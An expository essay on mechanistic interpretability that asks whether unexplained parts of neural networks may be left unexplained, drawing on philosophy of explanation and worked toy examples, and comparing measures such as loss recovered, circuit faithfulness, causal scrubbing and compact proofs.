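# Should the unexplained parts of neural networks be accepted or explained?

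## What is unexplained in a network whose every number is known?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on learned numbers rather than written rules. Engineers choose the arithmetic the program performs and the examples it learns from, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Language models such as Claude and GPT are networks of this kind. Interpretability is the study of what the adjusted numbers do. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number and repeat every calculation, but may still not know why it produced one answer rather than another.

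Researchers at Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see. They can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. Much is still unexplained, and researchers disagree about whether they may leave some of it that way for good or must explain every part.

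We can know what a neural network is for and what each of its operations does without knowing which procedure those operations add up to. In one arithmetic problem described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the final number came first inside the model, and the steps that supposedly led to it came afterwards. A model that really calculated its way to the number could have the same architecture, training objective and printed working. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that there is no puzzle, because engineers designed and built these systems and know their structure, their purpose and the function that training is supposed to approximate. They add that pendulums and databases can also surprise us, though experts understand them well enough. Most of this is correct, but it doesn't tell us which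 procedure a trained network follows. Guest and colleagues are more convincing when they complain that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these debates.

### The parts and their names

A weight is one of the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and, in a common design, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so the neuron outputs 0. This output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, so a layer of 512 neurons produces a list of 512 numbers for each fragment of text. A component is any part that researchers can study by itself: a neuron, a layer, a group of weights, or a direction, which is a fixed mixture of activations, such as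 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally and uses, for instance that the text is in Hebrew. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature. Mostly this is not so. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic: it responds to several things that look unrelated to an observer. (A much-cited neuron in a vision model responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, though researchers now dispute whether those two are really unrelated.)

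The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. Suppose all five directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature at full strength then also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two. Subtracting a small constant and then setting negative values to zero removes both errors. This method fails when several features occur at once, so it is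 useful only if they are rare. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues worked through a case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the network always guesses between two words, and the average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces error, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features.

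To pull features apart, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the list of activations, b a constant, each d a direction in the dictionary and each f the strength of that feature on the present input. Training penalises the autoencoder both for bad reconstructions and for using many features at once, so most of the f's are zero. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely, but they also made dictionaries as small as 512 and as large as 131,072. The analyst picks the size. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether a network is really composed of such features or whether features are a convenient description made after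 the fact.

That formula is an approximation. An explanation's remainder is whatever it leaves unaccounted for, and here the simplest remainder is the difference between the formula's two sides.

Researchers also want to understand how a network computes its features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares activations to a model's thoughts and weights to its code, and notes that reading the thoughts does not immediately explain the computation that produced them. Explaining it requires circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. In a circuit for absolute value, one neuron passes on x when x is positive, another passes on −x when x is negative, and a later neuron adds their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour through causal steps like these.

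### Opaque to whom?

People call a network opaque for two largely unrelated reasons. The first is lack of access. A bank's customer cannot see the model that turned down an application, and most outside scientists cannot fully examine the largest language models. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes that a few private firms now build and study the most capable systems and give others limited access to the models, the data and the experiments. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity. The second reason is that even the engineers inside the firm, who have full access, cannot explain the network's answers. This section concerns only the second problem. The philosopher Chirimuuta is right that "black box" is, strictly speaking, the wrong name for it, since the builders know so much about what is inside.

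Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, divides the engineers' problem into two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. To find out where opacity comes from, Søgaard takes a simple model that everyone can follow and adds one property of neural networks at a time. Size makes the model opaque, but curved rather than straight-line responses do not, and neither do continuous quantities. Søgaard's example is a classifier that weighs up the positive and negative words in a film review. A person can see why the review counts as favourable when there are six such words, but not when there are thousands, even though each word's weight still has a plain meaning and anyone could work it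 out from the training data.

Clearly labeling every component would not by itself make a large network understandable. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three demands one might make of a model: that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that someone understands the training procedure well enough to know it will work on new problems. A model can meet one of these demands and fail the others. For example, a deep decision tree (a long chain of if-then questions) has readable parts but can be harder to follow as a whole than a compact neural network.

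### Four meanings of "unexplained"

A competent team could study a neuron in the middle of a large language model for a month and still be unable to say what it does. The team might know that the neuron responds to contracts, recipes and some computer code, and that silencing it slightly changes the model's outputs.

The neuron may have an explanation that nobody has found yet. Contracts have numbered clauses, recipes have numbered steps, and some old programs had numbered lines, so the neuron may track position in a numbered list. The team would have missed this because it was looking at vocabulary. If so, the neuron belongs on a list of open problems, and the team should return to it with more examples or better tools.

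An explanation may also exist but be *not worth finding*. Suppose the team wants to know whether the model leaks private data, and silencing the neuron affects only the layout of recipes. They can leave the neuron unexplained. But they need the test to justify that decision, and the decision applies only to the question about private data. If their next project is about how the model drafts contracts, they need to check again whether the neuron matters.

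The explanation may also be *beyond human grasp*. In that case, the neuron does a definite and useful job, but its response depends on several thousand interacting conditions, and no shorter statement would be accurate. Studying the examples for another month would not help. The team would do better to look for a substitute, such as a rough summary with a known error rate or a computer-checked guarantee that the neuron can never shift an output by more than a certain amount. Before settling for a substitute, the team would need some reason to think that the limit is human understanding rather than current methods.

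Finally, there may be *nothing to explain*. Training starts from random weights, and this neuron's odd responses may be left over from that start because they did no harm. Silencing the neuron changes the outputs without making them better or worse on average. In that case, the team could describe how the responses arose, but the neuron would have no function to explain. The team should test this, for instance by retraining the network from a different random start to see whether anything similar appears. If nothing does, the team has some grounds to stop looking for a function.

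After one month, the team cannot tell which of the four situations it is in. The main evidence that a component is meaningless or beyond us is usually a failed search, which is consistent with all four. The team might dismiss a working component as noise and never know what it had missed. It might also look for meaning in noise and probably find a spurious pattern, since contracts, recipes and code have something in common if one looks for long enough.

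### Debts and limits

Both the puzzle and the idea that researchers owe an explanation for the unexplained parts go back at least to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) observed that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent could still predict such a computer's moves well by working out the most rational move, which meant treating the machine as if it had beliefs and goals. Dennett thought this was a legitimate way to predict the machine but did not explain its intelligence, because it took the machine's rationality for granted.

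Theories about inner parts can be empty in the same way. Someone who calls an event in the brain a "signal" or a "command" has assumed, without saying so, that something else in the brain is clever enough to read it. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence. The theorist has to repay it by finding the reader and breaking it down into mechanisms that need no cleverness; otherwise "a little man is concealed" in the theory. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine had refused to take out such loans. Dennett thought this was a mistake, because the most promising tactic was to treat inner events as messages first and then look for machinery that could work with them. More than thirty years later, *Calling in the Cartesian loans* (2005) repeated his demand for repayment, this time to the psychologist Daniel Wegner.

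Interpretability researchers make the same kind of assumption. A researcher who labels a direction "deception" and writes that later layers read it has assumed a reader that still has to be explained. Bricken and colleagues in effect include that explanation among their conditions for a useful set of features. They require that researchers be able to interpret both what makes a feature active and what it does to the layers downstream, and that the two interpretations agree. Assuming a reader may be riskier here than it was with chess machines. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that artificial systems, unlike people, cannot readily be explained by beliefs and intentions, which leaves a wide gap between low-level mechanisms and descriptions of behaviour.

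In *Intellectual Debt*, the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) applies that term to answers that people use before anyone knows why they work. Aspirin was such an answer for about a century, and machine learning now produces them everywhere. The later book chapter of the same name (Zittrain, 2022) describes the risks. A system without a theory behind it can fail without warning on unusual inputs, and several such systems can interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Zittrain does not think every answer needs a theory. It hardly matters for a machine-made pizza recipe, but it does for a medical prediction, and he argues that society should at least keep a record of where it relies on answers it cannot explain. His position is milder than Dennett's because he treats a missing explanation as a risk that one may decide to accept, whereas an unpaid loan of intelligence leaves a theory of intelligence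 without the explanation it was supposed to provide.

Both views conflict with the idea of a permissible limit, a gap that researchers may leave open for good. Some prominent people in the field suspect that such gaps exist. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, as saying that much of what is in neural networks may be in effect unobservable "dark matter". Xataka reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that for fundamental reasons we will probably never interpret what happens inside them. Other researchers have chosen less ambitious goals for practical reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. According to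 *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team, which long aimed to understand network mechanisms fully, has moved in a similar direction. However, a team can change its priorities and still hold that the unexplained parts should eventually be explained.

The two views place different obligations on the team with the puzzling neuron. On the debt view, the team may stop work at any time, but it has to record the neuron as unexplained, say which of its conclusions would fail if the neuron turned out to matter, and return to the case when tools improve. It needs no argument to keep the neuron listed as unexplained. Someone who believes in permissible limits asks for less work but more justification. The team may then remove the neuron from the list for good, provided it can show that the explanation is worthless, beyond human reach or non-existent, and that whatever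 the neuron does cannot undermine the conclusions the team wants to draw. A month without results is enough reason to leave the neuron on the list, but not to remove it.

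## When does an account of a component count as an explanation?

Researchers can always produce a complete record of a network's arithmetic. If that record counted as an explanation, no component would be unexplained. Most interpretability researchers want something more, and philosophers of science disagree about what else an explanation requires.

### One small network, three descriptions

Consider a network that reads two thermometers in a warehouse and outputs the higher temperature, so that an alarm can sound if either corner gets too hot. Its middle layer has three neurons. If the readings are a and b, the neurons' totals are a − b, b and −b. The last step adds the first two activations and subtracts the third. Writing z⁺ for the activation of a neuron whose total is z (so z⁺ is zero when z is negative), we get

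output = (a − b)⁺ + b⁺ − (−b)⁺

Readings of 7 and 4 degrees give 3 + 4 − 0 = 7, and readings of 2 and 5 give 0 + 5 − 0 = 5.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing a machine that processes information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The computational level covers the machine's goal and why that goal makes sense. Our network finds the higher of two temperatures, because one overheated corner is enough to start a fire. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the machine represents quantities. The network takes the second reading and adds the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds it. It represents the second reading with two neurons, one for temperatures above zero and one for temperatures below, because these neurons cannot output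 negative numbers. The implementation level covers the nine weights (each 1, −1 or 0), the multiplications and additions, and the chip that carries them out.

Every network has a complete record of its arithmetic for a given input, which amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation". They think it usually isn't a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Someone who checked every multiplication for 7 and 4 would not know what happens with 2 and 5. Even with more records, that person would still have to notice the pattern, which is easy with nine weights but infeasible with nine billion. A good explanation uses regularities to say a lot briefly. Brevity alone isn't enough, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

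Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, take the opposite view. They argue that the arithmetic already explains the output by the standards philosophers apply everywhere else. On one traditional account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and facts. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. In a clinic, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. We can deduce its classification from its weights, the image's pixel values and the rule that the most probable category wins. Extra layers would make the deduction longer, but it would still be a deduction. They argue that complexity destroys only our *understanding* of the explanation. They call turning one explanation into a more understandable one "interpretation".

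If Erasmus and colleagues are right about the word "explanation", no part of any network is unexplained. But the practical problem remains. A radiologist may want to know whether the network will misread images from a new scanner, and the deduction helps only in that one could run the network on those images and see. The radiologist needs what Erasmus and colleagues call an interpretation, and every question other authors ask about explanations, including whether gaps are acceptable, can also be asked about interpretations.

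### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger product around it. A chatbot usually includes software that picks each word at random according to the network's probabilities. If the chatbot answers the same question differently on two days, that software may be the reason.

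An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a failure is the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it. Activations exist, but they may not represent what a researcher thinks they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to mislead the network by inserting activations from a different input. The first neuron in the warehouse network passes all three as a representation of how much hotter the first thermometer is. When the first reading is higher, the neuron's activation equals the difference, and silencing it makes the output wrong. If we feed in readings of 2 and 5 but set this neuron to 3, the network outputs 8, a temperature that neither thermometer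 shows.

A *falsifiable* explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong, as these could have.

The *causal-mechanistic* condition is the most demanding. It requires an explanation to follow the chain of causes from start to finish, "without any unexplained gaps". For example, an explanation of why a heated metal rod expands must say that its atoms vibrate harder and sit further apart on average, which lengthens the rod. Citing the law that all metals expand when heated isn't enough. Nor is saying that the heart exists to pump blood, since this leaves out the valves and muscles. Taken literally, the condition means that a single uninterpreted layer disqualifies an explanation of the whole network, which would rule out most accounts of large models.

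### Same answers, different steps

A chain can have no gaps and still be the wrong chain. Suppose a researcher thinks that the warehouse network takes half the sum of the readings and adds half the distance between them:

output = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

Half the sum of two numbers plus half the difference between them always gives the larger number. For 7 and 4, this is 5.5 + 1.5 = 7. If a network outputs the larger of two numbers, an account that says it uses this method has *behavioural faithfulness*, which only requires that the outputs match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask for *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires the activations that follow from the explanation to be close to the network's actual activations at each layer, over some stated range of inputs.

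The half-sum account fails this test. Readings of 2 and 5 produce activations of 0, 5 and 0 in the middle layer, and so do readings of 1 and 5. Half the sum is 3.5 in the first case and 3 in the second, so no later step could recover it from that layer. The layer doesn't preserve the lower reading, which is necessary for calculating half the sum.

Researchers can seldom refute an explanation of a larger network so cleanly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite one published explanation that they would probably call explanatorily faithful, for a network that does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 plus 5 is 2). Some others, they note, match the model less well from layer to layer, and performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute the explanation for part of the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a more awkward case, in which two teams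 studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but described inconsistent mechanisms.

Explanatory faithfulness also cannot be the only standard, because the full record of the arithmetic meets it perfectly. It matches every activation exactly.

### Ranking the valid explanations

To choose between explanations that meet the four conditions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They say an explanation should fit the data, make sharp predictions, be plausible given what we already know and not contradict itself. It should also explain many observations together and, if possible, appeal to general laws about neural networks. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for deciding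 between explanations.

Simplicity can be measured in several ways, and they can rank the same explanations differently. One measure counts the things an explanation mentions, and another counts the bits needed to write it down. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with ten features from a dictionary of 4,096, and another uses eight features from a dictionary of 131,072. The second description mentions fewer features but takes more bits to name them. Each feature takes 12 bits to pick out from the smaller dictionary and 17 from the larger one, so the first description needs 120 bits and the second needs 136. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging autoencoders by description length gives researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

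An explanation is fruitful if it predicts observations that its authors did not have when they devised it. "Hard to vary" comes from the physicist David Deutsch and means, roughly, that one can't keep patching the explanation to fit bad news. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score each explanation E as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. Think of the neuron that responds to contracts, recipes and some computer code. If a researcher's explanation is just that list, and the neuron then fires for a hymn book, adding "hymns" may well improve the score. "Position in a numbered list" covers the hymns already, and it would be in trouble if the neuron fired for love letters.

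Ayonrinde and Jaburi also measure the gain from explaining things together, which they call "co-explanation". Suppose two neurons each fire for half of all inputs, always at the same time. An explanation that treats them separately gives a probability of ¼ to both firing, while one that traces them to a common cause gives ½, which is better by a factor of two, or one bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits research poorly on this measure because it mostly explains one circuit at a time. They criticize sparse autoencoders for a different reason, which is that some features help to rebuild the activations but hardly affect what the model does, so the analyst can adjust them freely.

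These ratings are the authors' own judgements. The virtues can conflict, and the authors give no general rule for how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. The virtues are also in some tension with the conditions, since simplicity favours leaving things out, whereas the ban on gaps requires including every step.

### May an explanation contain a black box?

Biologists faced this problem long before anyone tried to interpret a language model. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) hold that a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps that leave a step unintelligible. They call a description with a black box a *sketch*, and the black box marks where work remains.

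The main case is the discovery of how cells make proteins. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the energy came from and where assembly took place. It had no step that put the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. James Watson suggested in 1954 that amino acids fell into holes of different shapes along a strand of RNA. This made the step intelligible, but it was wrong. The RNA at the assembly site turned out to be too similar across species to account for such different proteins. The missing step, one of the most important parts of the mechanism, depended on messenger RNA and transfer RNA, which biologists had yet to identify.

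Machamer, Darden and Craver allow explanations to stop somewhere. Molecular biologists rarely explain chemical bonds in terms of quantum mechanics, because their field treats bonds as basic. Each field has its own bottom level, which can change. An interpretability researcher can therefore ignore transistors and probably needn't explain multiplication. But this doesn't excuse a gap in the middle of an explanation. Biologists stop at chemical bonds because they know what bonds do, but nobody knows what the contents of a black box do. Naming the box doesn't help. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) warns about models that hide missing details behind "filler terms", such as "integrates context" written next to a layer. Dennett would have objected that this label assumes the ability it is supposed to explain.

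Strevens argues in *Depth* that a good explanation leaves out causal details that affect *how* something happened but not *whether* it happened. It is the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the result or makes it highly probable. Suppose a glass falls off a table onto a stone floor and breaks. The exact height of the table affected where the pieces landed, but the glass would have broken at any ordinary height, so the exact height doesn't belong in the explanation. By the same reasoning, we may permanently leave a component unexplained if its inner details make no difference to what we want to explain.

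According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), Craver and Kaplan hold that some details are necessary for an explanation, because a model that only relates inputs to outputs merely describes the phenomenon again. In 2020 they rejected the charge that mechanists believe more detail always makes an explanation better. The same entry lists relevance among the norms of mechanistic explanation, so an explanation should also leave out irrelevant details on this view.

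The two sides still seem to disagree about why an explanation may leave details out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists omit details for legitimate practical reasons. For Strevens, leaving out a detail that makes no difference improves the explanation itself. If a researcher skips a detail for convenience, a colleague with more time can reasonably ask for it later, but there is no reason to ask for a detail that never belonged in the explanation.

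Others think detail can do harm. Epidemiologists often know that something causes a disease without knowing the steps in between. Dimarco argues in *Wishful intelligibility, black boxes, and epidemiological explanation* that filling in those steps can mislead scientists about how stable the cause is. Buijsman (2022) argues in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* that explanations of AI systems can become deeper by using more abstract variables, as well as by covering more cases or being more accurate.

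### One unexplained layer, two verdicts

Suppose a company uses a 12-layer network to send customers' emails to billing or technical support. A team has shown that the first five layers detect whether an email mentions an invoice and that the last six turn this signal into a decision, but it doesn't know what layer 6 does. The team replaces layer 6's entire output with a copy of the invoice signal, and the decision stays the same for all 10,000 emails it tests.

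By Machamer, Darden and Craver's standard, the team has a sketch. It knows what gets through layer 6 but not how, and it has no account of the layer's hundreds of other activations. It should mark the layer as a black box and plan more experiments. Layers do too many other things for interpretability researchers to safely treat "a layer passes on a signal" as a basic activity that needs no further explanation, though they might do so one day.

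By Strevens's standard, whether the account counts as an explanation depends on what the team wants to explain. If they want to know why a particular email about an invoice went to billing, the account is already complete, because any way of passing on the signal would have led to the same result. Describing the inside of layer 6 would make the explanation worse. But if they want to know how the network will treat emails unlike the 10,000, the inside may well make a difference, because the layer could also respond to a phrase that none of the 10,000 contained.

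I think Strevens has the better account of when an explanation of one decision is complete. But it is hard to apply, because a team has to know that the contents of the box make no difference before it has looked at them. Usually it knows this only for the inputs it has tried. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a case where trying inputs was not enough. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers who looked inside found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A team relying on the ordinary tests could have concluded that the inner workings of those neurons made no difference.

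### How exact, and by what measure?

A copy of the invoice signal reproduces only one property of layer 6. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as a matter of degree, so their definition alone doesn't determine whether the copy is close enough. They endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one only ever interprets a network at a given precision. Following a suggestion from Nora Belrose, they add that one also needs a metric to define precision.

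Whether an explanation counts as accurate can depend on the metric. Suppose the email network gives billing a probability of 51% and the explanation predicts 99%. The explanation gets the decision right, but its probability is far off. Or suppose it predicts 9,990 of the 10,000 decisions correctly. Its average accuracy is excellent, but the ten emails it gets wrong could be the only ten that report fraud.

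The standard may seem arbitrary, since almost anything would count as explained if the required precision were low enough. Requiring perfect precision doesn't remove the need to choose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise along with the useful part. At the extreme, it would be the complete record of the arithmetic that we started with. Any shorter explanation has to leave something out, and we can decide what to leave out only if we know what the explanation is for.

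Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that each network has one true division into parts. Researchers often worry when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several narrower ones, because they assume that only one version can be correct. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where scientists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating any one level as the real one. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

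Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, believe that a network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structures. They argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, even under intervention, it would be a miracle if it differed much from the ideal one. This is a good reason to think the explanation's success is not a coincidence, but it is less convincing as an argument for uniqueness, since a coarse account and a fine one can both predict well. For example, "The network adds the excess" and a description of all three neurons are both true of the warehouse network.

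But accepting several good explanations doesn't mean accepting bad ones. The half-sum account is wrong about the middle layer of the warehouse network, and no choice of purpose restores the lost reading. The standard depends on the purpose, roughly as an engineering tolerance does. A gap of a millimetre is fine in a garden gate but disastrous in a jet engine. Once a team has fixed the precision, the metric and the range of inputs, though, whether its explanation passes is a matter of fact, and the team can be wrong about it.

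The standard does become arbitrary if the team chooses it after seeing the results. With five metrics available, the team can probably find one that makes its explanation look good, so it should commit to one beforehand. The purpose is also open to criticism. If the company promises that reports of fraud will always reach a human, a high average over ordinary emails is the wrong target. The team then has to know far more about layer 6 than it would need to explain why one invoice went to billing.

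## How can the unexplained part be counted?

The team that skipped layer 6 of its email network might ask how much it left out. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this, and the same explanation can score 95% on one measure and fail another. The measures differ mainly in whether the researcher assumes that the unexplained part can be thrown away, stays at its average, might have the worst possible effect, or behaves like a series of coin tosses.

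### Loss recovered

Loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next, averaged over many fragments. To score an explanation of a layer, researchers replace the layer's activations with the ones the explanation predicts and measure the loss again. They also measure the loss after ablating the layer, which usually means setting its activations to zero. Then

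loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss under the explanation) / (ablated loss − model's own loss)

Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original network, 3.35 under the explanation and 10 under ablation. The score is the share of the increase under ablation that the explanation avoids, which is 6.65/7, or 95%. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the increase in loss under the explanation by the increase under ablation, which gives the missing part, 0.35/7, or 5%.

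The missing 0.35 may be a large loss of capability. One reason is that the ablated model is a very weak baseline. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 fragments would have a loss of 10.8, so an ablated model with a loss of 10 is barely better than guessing. If a predictor that used only the frequency of each fragment had a loss of 7, it would recover 43%.

Lowering the loss by the last few tenths also takes the most computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, a developer needs about nine times as much computing power to lower the loss from 3.35 to 3.0. An explanation that recovers 95% of the loss may therefore account only for the performance of a model trained with about a ninth of the computing power.

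Finally, 0.35 is an average over fragments. The explanation might be slightly wrong on all of them, or it might be perfect on 19 out of 20 and as bad as ablation on the twentieth, since 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 is also 3.35. If the fragments where it fails are the ones that involve arithmetic, the explanation has missed arithmetic entirely. Researchers who use this measure discard the remainder and record only the average damage, so they can't learn from it what the remainder contained.

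### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets three conditions for a circuit. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They attributed the model's preference for "Mary" to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. To test the claim, they froze all the other heads at their average activations on similar sentences with three different names.

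A circuit is *behaviourally faithful* if it does the task about as well as the whole model. The 26 heads kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit half the mechanism. Suppose that heads A and B can each produce the answer alone. A circuit that contains only A is faithful, but if we remove A from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still produces the answer using B. A circuit is *complete* if removing any set of its components from both the circuit and the model has about the same effect on each. It is *minimal* if removing any one of its components makes a difference once some set of other components is gone. The others may need to be removed first because a component can have a backup, and removing A makes no difference while B is there.

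When Wang and colleagues silenced the heads in GPT-2 that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that had been doing little took over. A simpler circuit without these backup heads was faithful but not complete. The larger circuit did better, but it has 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. A search for subsets where the circuit and the model behaved differently found some with large differences, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that gaps remained.

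The remainder here is everything outside the circuit, which the researchers ablate by holding it at its average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model can change a circuit's faithfulness score considerably. Wang and colleagues also tested only attention heads, leaving the model's other layers running. Those layers hold about two-thirds of the model's weights, excluding its vocabulary tables.

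### Causal scrubbing

Freezing a head shows whether it matters, but not whether the researcher is right about what it does. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test for both. The researcher first writes down which components matter and which property of the input each one represents. If a component represents only that property, any two inputs that share the property are interchangeable for that component. The researcher therefore swaps such inputs for that component and checks whether the network still works.

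For example, the warehouse network finds the higher of two thermometer readings, a and b, by computing (a − b)⁺ + b⁺ − (−b)⁺. Suppose our hypothesis is that the first neuron represents how much higher the first reading is, and that the other two together represent the second reading. We test it on readings of 7 and 4 as follows.

1. For the first neuron, we pick another input with the same difference, say 10 and 7, and copy the neuron's activation from there, which is 3.
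2. For the other two neurons, we pick an input with the same second reading, say 1 and 4, and copy their activations, which are 4 and 0.
3. We run the last step on the copied activations and get 3 + 4 − 0 = 7, which is right.
4. We repeat this for many inputs and compare the average loss with that of the untouched network.

If we had claimed that the first neuron represents only *whether* the first thermometer is hotter, then 20 and 5 would count as an equivalent input. The copied activation would be 15 and the network would output 19 degrees, so the hypothesis would fail. In a deeper network, researchers repeat the swaps layer by layer back to the input. If the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, they give it an activation from a random input.

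This disrupts the network less than setting the remainder to zero, because the network really produces each swapped activation. It is also a stricter test, because the researcher scrambles everything the hypothesis leaves out. But a hypothesis can pass for bad reasons. If we call the third neuron irrelevant and test only on summer readings, its activation is always zero and the swaps change nothing. In January, with readings of −2 and −5, the network would output 3 without that neuron instead of the correct −2. Errors can also cancel out. The test also can't distinguish between hypotheses that allow the same swaps, such as "this neuron represents the temperature in Celsius" and "this neuron represents the temperature in Fahrenheit". The vaguest hypothesis, that every detail of the middle layer matters, passes easily because it allows hardly any swaps.

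### Compact proofs

The results of all these tests depend on which inputs researchers tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead judge an explanation by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it makes possible.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studied small transformers (the design behind today's language models) that read k numbers and output the largest. With four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by running all of them, without any understanding of how the network works, but this becomes infeasible for larger k. Someone who knows that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output can avoid running every combination.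 They can check that larger numbers get more attention and that the copying works, then bound the error that the remaining attention could cause.

We can judge such a proof by its length, measured by the computation needed to check it, and by the accuracy it guarantees. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. This is good evidence for using proofs as a measure, at least on this one task.

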